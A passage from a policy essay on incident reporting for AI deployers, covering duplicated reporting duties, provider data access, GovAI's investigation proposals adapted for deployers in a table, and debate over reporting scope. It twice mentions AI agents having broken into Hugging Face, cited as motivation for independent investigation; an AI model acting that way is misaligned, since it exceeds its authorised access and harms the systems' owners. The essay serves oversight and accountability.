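Overlapping reporting duties add cost without adding information. Wei and Heim count 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. They contrast this with the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes a single report of an event such as a chemical spill or rail accident and passes it to the right agencies. An AI regulator could accept one common form with extra pages for each authority, and treat the time of the first submission as the filing time for all of them. The agencies would still have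 to agree on definitions so that the lender doesn't need four separate investigations to complete the form.

### When the provider holds the data

Our lender can count its refusals, but if the model runs on the provider's servers, the lender may not have the logs or know when the provider changed the software. Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of an incident are often scattered among cloud companies, developers and deployers, so nobody sees them all.

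A large bank can demand access in its contract, while a small lender has to accept the standard terms. The law should therefore require providers to give deployers a minimum set of data: version dates, logs of the deployer's own cases, outages and known faults at other customers. A provider with genuine trade secrets could send those parts directly to the regulator. If a provider refuses to supply the data, the lender should report what it asked for and when, because a blank field would hide the problem. The regulator should then pursue the provider rather than fine the lender, which has less power to solve the problem.

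### Proposals for independent investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, limited voluntary investigations produced useful lessons but left important questions open, according to GovAI, a research organisation. Its September 2026 proposals are for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Most have a counterpart for deployers:

| GovAI's proposal | A version for deployers |
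|---|---|
| Report near misses | Report faults that a person or backup check caught, above a set size |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Cover trials before launch and AI tools that only staff use |
| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | Do so when someone dies, the cause is disputed or many deployers are affected |
| Make it easier to attribute agents' actions | Log which AI tool acted, through which account and on whose instructions |
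| Specify what data to preserve | Keep the model version, settings, inputs, outputs and staff overrides |
| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | Try it in one industry and measure whether companies report more of the cases found by outsiders |
| Require repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | Set a repair date, retest the system and warn others who use the same model |

CSET proposes a permanent, independent agency to investigate AI incidents. If a fixed threshold, such as 1,000 people harmed, triggered investigations of deployers, the agency would waste some effort on faults whose cause is already known, such as the ignored parental benefit. The regulator should be free to skip such cases but should publish its reasons. When it orders an investigation, it should choose the investigators and pay them from the levy that funds the auditors.

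GovAI and the California study differ on how much to report. Bommasani and colleagues recommend beginning with a narrow set of tightly defined harms, because officials elsewhere have been overwhelmed by irrelevant reports. They would combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. GovAI wants a wider duty, and California's experience supports this, because the state's narrow definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. But Bommasani and colleagues also want agencies to review the criteria regularly, and suggest giving agencies the power to expand them. For deployers, a regulator could start with a short list of events that staff can recognise without a lawyer, then add to it when audits or complaints reveal harm that the list missed. The regulator needs the legal power to expand the list itself, since a legislature may take years to close each gap.
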